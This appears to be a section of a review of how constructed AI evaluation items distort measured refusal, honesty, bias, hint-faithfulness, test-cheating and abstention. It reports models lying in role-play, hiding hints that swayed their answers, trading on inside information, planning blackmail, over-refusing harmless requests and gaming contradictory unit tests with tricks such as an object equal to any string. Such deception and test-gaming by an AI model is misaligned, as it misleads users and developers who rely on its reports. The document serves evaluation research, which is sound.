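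Jordan also shows that a refusal score depends on whether the evaluator counts requests blocked outside the model. Anthropic runs a separate filter that can stop a request before Claude Opus 5 finishes a reply. On HarmBench, Opus 5 itself refused 59.7% of the requests, the lowest share of the six models, but the filter blocked another 34.6%. On the OR-Bench hard set, Opus 5 refused 6.2% and the filter blocked 17.4%. An evaluator who ignored the filter would underestimate how often the system stops both harmful and harmless requests.

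### Role-play, advice and honesty

Tests of honesty often ask a model to play someone with a reason to lie. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, took 371 such role-play items from earlier work and made them sound more like messages from real users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven shorter, more conversational versions of each item. The researchers kept the version that a linear probe rated most like real use, or the original if no version scored higher. They gave the original and the chosen version to six models, and other models judged whether each reply was honest, deceptive or a refusal by comparing it with sample answers. These are the numbers of replies in each class before and after rewriting:

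| Model | Deceptive | Honest | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 350 → 204 | 21 → 83 | 0 → 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 → 204 | 23 → 72 | 12 → 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 205 → 97 | 24 → 141 | 142 → 133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 234 → 147 | 54 → 73 | 82 → 150 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 342 → 258 | 21 → 50 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 291 → 281 | 49 → 54 | 31 → 36 |

Deception fell by about 25 percentage points on average. It fell most for Llama 3.3, by 39 points, and hardly changed for the smallest model. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to evaluation awareness.

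Their printed example suggests another explanation. In the original item, the model plays an employee who has missed an important deadline. The prompt says the employee wants to avoid responsibility and might consider making an excuse or shifting the blame. The manager then asks why the project was late. Claude, speaking as the employee, blamed unexpected technical problems, and the judge classified the reply as deceptive.

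In the rewritten version, a user describes the same situation in the first person, admits to thinking about shifting the blame, and asks what to tell the manager. Claude sympathised, recommended taking responsibility and offered to help draft an honest explanation. The judge classed this reply as honest.

The rewording keeps the facts and tone of the situation much the same but changes the model's task. In the original version, the model had to speak for a character with a motive to lie. In the reworded version, it had to advise someone who was considering a lie. A model could write a convincing lie for the character and then advise the person to tell the truth without having become more honest. Neither version tests whether the model would lie to its own user about something it had done, which is what many evaluators of honesty most want to know.

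The change of task was part of the method. Xiong and colleagues instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn the other character's question into one that the narrator asks, such as "what should I say when ...?" They checked by hand that all 371 rewrites kept the original intent, but a rewrite can keep the character's goal and still give the model a different task.

Another rewrite changed the facts as well. In the original, a character wants to spread false rumours about a colleague competing for the same promotion. The new version is a request for ways to reinforce negative impressions of the colleague's work. It leaves out that the rumours are false, so a model could answer it without inventing anything.

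The probe scores do not resolve the doubts about the original explanation. Rewriting raised the share of items that passed the probe's threshold for resembling real use only from 14.8% to 26.4%, and the detection studies described earlier give reasons to doubt what this probe measures. When the researchers altered sentences at random as a control, the share was 15.1%, but they did not measure how these random changes affected deception. They also found that the larger models were more likely to stop deceiving when a rewrite had raised the probe score more. A switch from role-play to a user's own question could have caused both the higher score and the drop in deception.

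To separate the effects of style and task, an evaluator would need four versions of each item: role-play and advice, each in a formal and a conversational style. If conversational role-play also reduced deception, that would be evidence that style has an effect, but not yet evidence of evaluation awareness.

In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the models gave more deceptive replies to the original test items than to the rewritten ones. If the rewritten items are closer to real use, the original test understates honesty, even though Xiong and colleagues describe ordinary benchmark scores as optimistic upper limits on a model's trustworthiness. However, the 25-point difference can't be used to estimate the error, because the task changed.

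### Company details and hiring bias

Many tests of hiring bias give a model only a résumé and a question, with a name or pronoun to indicate the applicant's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added context an employer might supply: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some versions an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

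The gaps in interview rates were close to zero with the simple prompts but rose to as much as 12 percentage points with the added details. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, grew from 2 points to 11. The racial gap was between 6 and 9 points when GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer yes or no with details about Meta in the prompt. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

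This comparison is better controlled than the honesty experiment. Both groups of applicants received the same added text, so subtracting one group's interview rate from the other's cancels any general effect of a longer prompt. The measure is also signed, which avoids the problem with flip rates described earlier.

Karvonen and Marks also tested this by changing the models' activations. They used a separate set of synthetic examples to find the directions along which activations differed with an applicant's race or gender. As four open models processed the résumés, the researchers moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along those directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in all cases and usually below 1. This links the gaps to the race and gender information in the résumés, although a direction learned from names may also encode associations with age or class.

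The added details may still have changed the task. Deciding whether someone deserves an interview differs from deciding whether they are among the best tenth of applicants. A culture page also gives the model information about what the employer values. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity might explain the direction of the gap, but when they removed those statements, gaps of similar size remained. A model may already associate Meta with such values, but the gap ran in the same direction for General Motors and Palantir.

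A stricter standard can also widen the gap in interview rates between two groups without strengthening the model's preference. Suppose belonging to one group always adds 0.5 to the log-odds of an interview. If the model would interview 97% of applicants from the other group, it would interview about 98% from the favored group, a gap of 1 point. If it would interview 50% from the other group, it would interview 62% from the favored group, a gap of 12 points. The same preference can therefore go unnoticed when the standard is lenient. Reporting the shift in log-odds alongside the interview rates would show whether the context had created the preference or only made it easier to detect.

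The effects were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap when the prompt included only the Meta details, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

Their more detailed prompts are still constructed. They acknowledge that most lacked a detailed job description, which any real screening would include, and they did not compare their results with decisions by a working hiring system. The experiment is good evidence that simple templates can miss bias, but it does not show how large the bias would be in a company's actual hiring.

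### The exact wording of a published scenario

A test item can also develop a peculiarity after it is published. In 2024, researchers published a scenario in which a model under pressure can trade on inside information. Later testers wrote 200 rewordings of it, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran each one 100 times per model. Llama 3.3 took part in the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs with the exact published wording, but in about 1% of runs with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run.

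Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 also failed more often on rewordings about as long as the published prompt, and Qwen 3's failure rate rose from zero on much shorter versions to about 30% on slightly shorter ones. Much shorter versions may leave out some of the pressure that makes the trade tempting, so they don't isolate the effect of wording. Length itself may also matter, since Llama 2 failed more often as prompts grew longer, with no peak at the published one.

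One possible explanation is that later models were trained on the scenario and on accounts of models misbehaving in it, although the original researchers had included a marker string to help developers keep it out of training data. Nobody has established the cause. Whatever it is, a model that fails mainly on the published prompt will look less safe than it would in other situations of the same kind. An evaluator who used only that prompt could not detect the difference, however many times they ran it.

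### Comparing the directions of error

If the reworked versions are closer to real use, the original tests are wrong in different directions. Blunt harmful requests would make models look safer than they are, and harmless requests that sound suspicious would make them look more prone to over-refusal. Role-play would make models look more deceptive than they are, and simple hiring templates would make them look fairer.

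Evaluation awareness alone cannot easily explain this pattern. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test should have deceived less on the artificial role-play items, but the models deceived more on them. The type of cue explains the pattern better. Alarming words encourage refusal whether or not a request is harmful, and a role in a story encourages a model to lie for reasons that have little to do with its honesty towards users.

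The evidence is stronger for some of the four directions than for others. The hiring result is the best supported because it compares two groups within the same context. The refusal result is large, but the experiment included neither a neutral edit nor a sample of real requests. The over-refusal estimate depends on whose definition of a harmless request the evaluator accepts. The honesty result has the weakest support because the rewriting changed the task.

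Developers therefore cannot correct all their benchmarks by the same amount, or even in the same direction. Averaging the scores does not solve the problem. If a refusal test overstates safety by 20 points and an honesty test understates it by 20, the average is correct, but a developer who relies on it could release a model that helps with harmful requests too often.

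## Experiments that plant a hint, a contradiction or a gap

Some evaluators edit a task, by adding or removing material, to test whether a model mentions what it should, such as a hint that swayed its answer, a unit test that contradicts the instructions, or a missing fact. The model fails if it doesn't mention the problem. It is hard to know whether a model that ignores a planted fault would also ignore one that arose by accident.

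### Hints and whether models admit using them

Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model's answer changed to the suggested one. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the written reasoning openly relied on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for keywords such as "professor" and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The results below cover five of the hints, because the sixth, which moved the target answer to the first position, changed too few answers to analyse.

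| Hint | Answers changed | Admitted (Sonnet) | Admitted (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

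By Sonnet's count, models admitted to social pressure least often. The professor's opinion ranked second from the bottom on that count but first on the word search. If a model writes that a professor favours B and then argues for B on other grounds, a word search counts that as an admission, while a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not.

Some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question once without a hint and did not add an irrelevant sentence as a control. Suppose such a sentence would change 9% of answers, and a third of those changes would match the hinted answer by chance. Every row of the table would then include about 180 cases in which the model had no use of the hint to admit. Excluding them would raise Sonnet's figure for the supposed earlier answer from 35.5% to about 49%, and its figure for the stolen answer key from 79.4%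 to about 84%. The correction is largest for the weakest hint because it has the fewest genuine cases. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

The wording of the hint may matter as well. DeepSeek-R1 admitted using hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test but 39% in an earlier test by Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to notice and mention. But the model may also have been updated between the tests, and Young's judge used a broader definition of admission, so the 36-point difference cannot be attributed to wording alone.

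Evaluators must also choose whether to read the model's reasoning, its answer or both. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model that reasons before it answers. In 55.4% of them, keywords from the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In only 11.8% did they appear in neither. A user who reads only the answer would therefore miss most of the hints that a developer could see by monitoring the reasoning.

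### What a hint changes

A hint that cites an expert is supposed to offer evidence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, attributed the same suggestion to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. They sampled three small open models hundreds of times per question, so they could measure changes in probability rather than single flips. For a question *q*, a suggested answer *i* and a source *s*, the log-odds of the suggested answer rose by approximately

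*α*ₛ + *η*(*q*, *i*),

where *α*ₛ depends only on the source and *η* on the question and the answer suggested. On average, the rise was much the same whether the model had initially given the answer a 10% or a 90% chance. The professor had the largest effect, but the dog had almost exactly as much as the friend.

In two of the models, the suggestion raised the answer's probability even when the prompt said that its source was correct 25% of the time (chance level with four options) or 0% of the time. Much of a hint's effect therefore seems to come from simply naming an answer. A model that says it deferred to the professor would pass Young's test, although its explanation might be largely wrong.

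The same rise in an answer's log-odds is more likely to change a model's first choice when the model was already unsure. Hint tests score only the changed answers, so they mostly cover questions the model was unsure about.

### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short explanation omits some of what influenced an answer. In their hint tests on three small models, the written reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with an ellipsis. For one model and type of hint, this changed the answer 60% of the time, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it omitted the hint.

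They also measured how often an admission would turn up if the model tried again. For a question with *n* samples that gave the hinted answer, of which *c* mentioned the hint, their measure is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. It gives the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentions the hint. With a professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference.

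Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the measure rises with *k* whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of samples, independently each time, would score 0.89 at *k* = 16. Someone overseeing the model normally has only one sample to read, and it would omit the hint 87% of the time. The difference between hint types is more informative, since it suggests that models can readily put some influences into words and not others.

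Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced how a hint affects a model's answer when its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They selected 40 questions on which a professor's hint had swayed a model, and for each they found reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences they supplied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often.

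The written steps did help produce the answer, but they would not show a reader why they favoured one answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning often rationalises an answer while omitting its real causes. Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on the use. An overseer needs the steps to find a mathematical slip, but needs the missing cause to detect favouritism.

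Macar and colleagues also found an artifact in related tests that edit a model's reasoning. When they inserted handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into a model's plan to blackmail someone, the model's behaviour hardly changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects. The handwritten sentences often fitted the context badly, and the model ignored or overrode them. Tests that rely on such insertions can therefore underestimate how much written reasoning affects behaviour.

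### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests are becoming useless for the strongest models because these models stop following the hints, which leaves nothing to score. They call this the *vanishing signal problem* and cite Anthropic's admission that it had no viable test of faithful reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problem had not reached every model by March 2026, since hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average in each model that Young tested. But hint tests will depend increasingly on a few unusual questions as models improve and hints change fewer answers.

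Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. They asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. One answer must be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered no to both questions about an Indian river and an Argentine salt flat. It compared hemispheres to answer the first question, but for the second it argued that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of one another.

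Contradictions can also come from random error, so Arcuschin and colleagues sampled each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards yes or no across similar questions, and its errors had to be in the same direction as that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, compared with two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

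Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using hints only 25% of the time. That figure and the reversed-question rate have different denominators, so comparing them does not show that hint tests greatly exaggerate the model's unfaithfulness. If a hint changes 20% of a model's answers and the model admits a quarter of those changes, it conceals the hint in 75% of influenced cases but in only 15% of all questions. The reversed-question rate is a share of all pairs, including the many on which the model had no bias to conceal. It may also include cases that are not unfaithful, since Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question could change which facts a model recalls. They also note that their questions, though free of hints, did not come from real users.

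Tests that use decisions about people are closer to the concerns behind hint tests. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose features that might sway hiring, loan and admissions decisions, then added or removed each feature and checked whether the reasoning cited it. A sentence about religious affiliation made Claude Sonnet 4 approve loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. When the decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The applications are still edited, but the edits lack the most artificial feature of a hint, which is that it supplies the answer.

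Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested whether constructed unfaithfulness resembles the kind that people identify in ordinary reasoning. They trained linear probes on two kinds of constructed case and applied them to about 1,300 pieces of model reasoning that human annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Probes trained on cases where the model had been instructed to start from an answer and justify it did not transfer to the human-labelled set. Probes trained on cases where the model did not mention a hint did transfer, but only for some models and sources of questions.

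Hint tests therefore capture something that also occurs without hints, and they do so better than asking a model to rationalise. But the annotators' labels are an imperfect reference because they closely tracked errors. Of the reasoning labelled unfaithful, 69% led to wrong answers, and whether the answer was wrong was enough to predict the labels with an AUROC of 0.70. A probe may therefore do well partly by detecting mistakes.

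A more direct check is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues showed other models one model's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. They took the similar cases from existing datasets because edited cases can be implausible, for example by describing a medically inconsistent patient. Their score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 70% to 79% scores 0.3. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models.

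The same idea could distinguish an artifact from concealment in a hint test. If someone reading the reasoning correctly predicts that the model would answer differently without the hint, little is hidden, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. The omission is misleading if the reader confidently predicts no change. The evaluator would still need an irrelevant sentence as a control, and repeated samples, to establish that the hint changed the answer.

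### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong and colleagues ran ImpossibleBench in a one-off version, which has a single wrong expected result, and a conflicting version, which has the correct result plus an incompatible one. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones, and each pass counted as cheating. The broken test files described earlier do not explain the gap. Even if GPT-5 failed every item with a broken file, its pass rates on the working items would be about 90% and 67%, which are about as far apart.

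The two versions came from the same tasks, so the 22-point difference is due to the edit. One possible reason is that a one-off test can look like a requirement. A programmer who sees a test expecting 5 may conclude that the written description was careless and write a program that returns 5. No ordinary program can satisfy two incompatible tests, so passing them takes a trick. But that also makes conflicting versions harder to cheat on, and their contradiction is easier to see, so the difference does not show how many one-off passes were innocent.

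Models may have good reason to treat a test as part of the specification. In a large software project, a bug description often leaves details open, and the tests settle them. LiveCodeBench tasks are self-contained and fully described, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of their one-off versions. The tools and number of steps also differed between the benchmarks, but the low pass rate is what we would expect if many of the SWE-bench passes came from genuine uncertainty about whether to trust the description or the tests.

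The main argument against this defence is that Zhong and colleagues told the models what to do. Their strictest prompt, used for the main results on LiveCodeBench and adapted for SWE-bench, instructed the model to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the described behaviour. A model that noticed the inconsistency and silently satisfied the test broke that instruction, whatever it believed about the specification. The argument is less clear for looser prompts, one of which instructed models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, an impossible task. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest, so a developer who used only the loose prompt would have learned more about the effect of the instructions than about the model.

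It is often clear from the code whether a model misunderstood the requirements or deliberately cheated. To pass one conflicting test, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its calls and returned a different answer on the second. Neither program reflects an honest reading of the requirements. A case from Django, a web framework, was harder to judge. The task was to stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test expected an outdated one to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the outdated name priority, citing compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

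Their breakdown of cheating methods cannot show how common such cases are. They told the model classifying the transcripts that every transcript showed a successful attempt to cheat, so it had no category for honest mistakes. An evaluator could instead run each program on inputs the tests do not cover. A model that took the altered test as the requirement should apply the new rule consistently, while one that was gaming the test would change only the tested case. It would also help to make a neutral edit, in which the test settles a point the description leaves open. A model that follows neutral and contradictory tests equally often is deferring to tests in general.

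Models also cheated more when they had no acceptable alternative. The standard set-up kept returning failed tests to the model and asking it to continue. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The standard version therefore probably understates how safe the two OpenAI models are when a developer is available to answer questions. However, the option to flag a task also suggests that something may be wrong with it, so the lower rates may somewhat understate the models' tendency to cheat.

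### Questions with a missing fact

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that test whether models decline to answer when they should. In some, the questions were unanswerable from the start, because nobody knows the answer or the question rests on a false premise. For three others, Kirichenko and colleagues made questions unanswerable by taking problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU, three standard exams, and deleting everything before the final question. A word problem about a baker's sales might become just "How many loaves are left?"

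The two kinds of item can give very different impressions of how well models abstain. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers but did poorly on most other kinds. A question about an unsolved mystery is complete, and a model may have learned the standard reply. But people who omit a necessary fact usually don't realise it. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

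Deleting the whole context is a cruder edit than that omission, and it could raise or lower the score. A bare question about loaves is obviously incomplete, so a model might detect the gap more easily than in the owner's message, and the score would then overstate safety. But exam questions normally have answers, and their style may lead a model to supply one. A model may also have memorized the original problem, since the exams are public. It would then fill the gap with the deleted facts, and the benchmark would record a failure to abstain.

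Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing context. Comparing the invented facts with the deleted ones would show whether the models were remembering the original problems. For example, a model that restores the correct number of loaves has probably seen the problem before, but one that makes up a different number would mislead a real user.

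Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested models on mathematics problems made unanswerable by several kinds of edit, including deleting key information and adding unrealistic conditions. The prompt explicitly allowed models to answer "I don't know". Qwen3-14B abstained on 54% of the unanswerable problems in one collection and 82% in another, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% and 31%. The first collection draws on harder competition problems, so the difference may reflect difficulty as well as editing. Either way, a model's abstention rate depends on which collection is used.

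Liu and colleagues also interrupted models that were failing to abstain and asked them to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Many explained it correctly, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models recognise the flaw but fail to act on it. But the question itself reveals that there is a flaw. Asking it about the intact problems too would show how readily the models invent an explanation. Evidence from linear probes is less leading. By the end of the reasoning, most probes separated answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

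### Why each item needs its intact twin

A model that abstains on a damaged question may have detected the damage, or it may abstain on every question. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, distinguished these cases using 194 questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. One version included the correct answer, and in the other they replaced it with a wrong one. Eight models answered both versions three times. The last column below gives approximate values calculated from the overall accuracy they report.

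| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Rise (points) | Chose the right answer when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 | 57% |
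| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 51% of the questions whose right answer had been removed, and almost as often when the answer was present. An evaluator who used only the edited questions would have credited it with noticing the missing answer each time it abstained. Removing the right answer raised abstention by 5.05 percentage points on average, and only the increases for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

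A model can notice that the right answer has been removed only if it knew that answer, so the rise in abstentions is best judged against the share of intact questions the model got right. ChatGPT Astra got about 34% right, so its 11-point rise amounts to about a third of those questions. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol got 58% right but abstained only 1.9 points more often after the removal, or about one-thirtieth. Some of Sol's correct answers were probably guesses, but even allowing for those, it nearly always chose a wrong answer where it had previously chosen the right one. A model that doesn't know what an obscure paper found is right to abstain even on an intact question, although Wilcox and colleagues count that as a fault.

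Two features of the items could make models look worse than they are. No expert checked the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong answers may be defensible. The option "I abstain from answering" also doesn't mean "none of these is correct", so a model that recognises the gap may still pick the closest option because exams usually reward that. An evaluator could check whether the model knew the answer by asking the question without options. If the model then states the removed finding, but picks a wrong option without objecting when shown the list, it has failed to report something it knew.

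The same method works for missing images and files. An evaluator might remove the chart from a question about it, or ask an agent to summarise a report that is not in its folder, and check whether the model says that something is missing. Such gaps also occur in ordinary use, when an upload fails or someone moves a file. A model can sometimes guess reasonably at a multiple-choice question without the chart, so the evaluator should count an answer as a failure only if it describes things the model could not have seen. For an agent, the record of its actions is more useful than its final message. An agent that tried to open the report, received an error and delivered a summary without mentioning the error has misled the user. An agent that found an older copy and said so has done nothing wrong, even if an automatic grader that checks for the words "file not found" marks it as a failure.

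## Comparisons with failures found in real use

Most of the experiments described so far compare constructed items with each other. Other studies also use natural cases that someone has found and labelled. False statements are a good first example because a reader can check a sentence against its source without knowing why the model wrote it.

Besides the synthetic and semi-natural benchmarks described earlier, Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural ones, in which models do an ordinary task and people mark any errors. They class HaluEval-Wild as semi-natural even though it consists of real user queries, because its makers selected queries that tend to make models fail. They argue that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, but do not measure whether it does. Other benchmarks contain both kinds of error, so results on the two can be compared directly.

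### The effect of rarity

A detector can look much worse in real use than in testing because real errors are rarer than errors in the test set, even if the constructed errors are perfectly realistic. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty texts (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In a balanced set of 1,000 texts, it flags 450 of the 500 faulty texts and 25 of the 500 sound ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 95%.

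Now suppose only 1.7% of the texts are faulty, as in the real peer reviews that two experts checked for *HalluPeer*. Among 1,000 reviews, 17 contain an error. The detector catches about 15 of them and wrongly flags about 49 sound reviews, so its precision is only 24%. In general, if *π* is the share of faulty texts, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate,

precision = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

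This fall in precision does not come from an artifact, since the detector flags each kind of text at the same rate as before. To look for artifacts, researchers should compare recall and false-alarm rates because, unlike precision and F1 (which combines precision with recall), they do not depend on how common errors are.

### Errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* made its synthetic errors by having a model alter sentences in human-written reviews, for example by changing a number. It trained detectors on altered reviews from one machine-learning conference, ICLR, and tested them on altered and real reviews from another, NeurIPS. The table also includes an untrained model that received only instructions. The false-alarm rates for altered reviews are calculated from the reported accuracy and recall, assuming equal numbers of altered and unaltered reviews.

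| Detector | Recall, altered reviews | False alarms, altered set | Recall, real reviews | False alarms, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 87% | 11% | 80% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 85% | 13% | 100% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 61% | 35% | 95% | 29.5% |

The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 real reviews, including all 20 that contained an error. Its precision was therefore 7%, compared with 87% on the altered set. Nearly all of this drop is due to errors being rarer in real reviews. If half the real reviews had contained an error, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 82%.

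The detectors also rank differently on altered and real reviews. On the altered set, the small trained model has the highest average of recall and correct clearances, at 88%, compared with 63% for the untrained model. On real reviews, the small model comes last at 78%, below the untrained model at 83%. An evaluator with only the altered reviews would have chosen the detector that misses the most real errors. But the evidence for this reversal is thin, because the small model caught only three fewer of the 20 errors than the untrained one.

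Training raised Qwen3-32B's average by 23 points on the altered set but by only 6 on real reviews. The trained model may have learned partly to recognise how injected errors are written. To check this, the researchers had two other models inject the errors. The detector's F1 fell by at most about 0.02, and they concluded that the detector does not rely on superficial artifacts. But the other models followed the same taxonomy and instructions, so any traces left by the taxonomy or instructions would still have been present.

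The real errors may also have been easier to catch. The experts could label only the errors they noticed, and those may be easier for a model to notice too. If the experts missed subtle errors, the detectors' measured recall on real reviews is too high.

The trained models' false alarms probably rose because the sound reviews in the benchmark were unusually reliable, while the real sample included all kinds. Before altering any reviews, the researchers had discarded those that did not agree closely with the meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' opinions. Real reviewers also quote exaggerated claims from the papers they are criticising, and the detector sometimes attributed these claims to the reviewer. Experts examined 200 passages that the detector had flagged in a larger collection of real reviews and confirmed only 11 as errors.

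Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, caught 17 of the 20 real errors and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the sound reviews, so about five in six of its flags were correct. The synthetic tests did not include Opus 4.7, but they did include GPT-5.2, which scored well below the trained models. A developer might have concluded from those tests that special training was essential.

### Errors in image captions

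In peer reviews, two of the three detectors in the table caught a larger share of the real errors than of the synthetic ones. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in the opposite direction. They had Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images in captions of about 200 words, and paid annotators to correct the mistakes. The corrections show which words were wrong. For the synthetic version, another model inserted new errors into the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 then tried to find the inserted errors without seeing the image, and the researchers removed any it found.

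The models under test received the image and the caption and had to mark the wrong words. These are their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Synthetic errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The rarity of real errors cannot explain most of this gap, because about 63% of the original captions contained at least one error, and recall fell as well as precision. The mix of error types cannot explain most of it either, because the gap also appears within individual types. Gemini 3 Pro found 72% of the wrong words in synthetic errors about colour but 10% in real ones. For errors about text in the image, it found 88% in synthetic errors and 40% in real ones.

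Another possible cause is that annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends, which affects natural errors more because nobody planted them. Belikova and Rykov estimated this disagreement on a different set of model errors by scoring each annotator's markings against the majority of the others. The average character-level F1 was 0.65. If annotators disagree about as much on captions, this could lower a score substantially but not to 0.10.

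Wang and colleagues suggest that injected errors are easier to detect because they are local changes to a correct text, whereas real errors are tied to how the model wrote the caption. Selection probably contributes too, because a leading model made every real error while looking at the image, so other models are likely to misjudge the same details. An injected error can concern a detail that any model sees clearly. Removing the errors that GPT-5.2 could find from the text alone does not make the remaining ones hard to see.

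The annotators also earned 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for one without, which gave them a reason to report doubtful errors. Such reports would lower the scores on the real set, although other annotators cross-checked the work and the researchers rejected batches that were less than 97% accurate.

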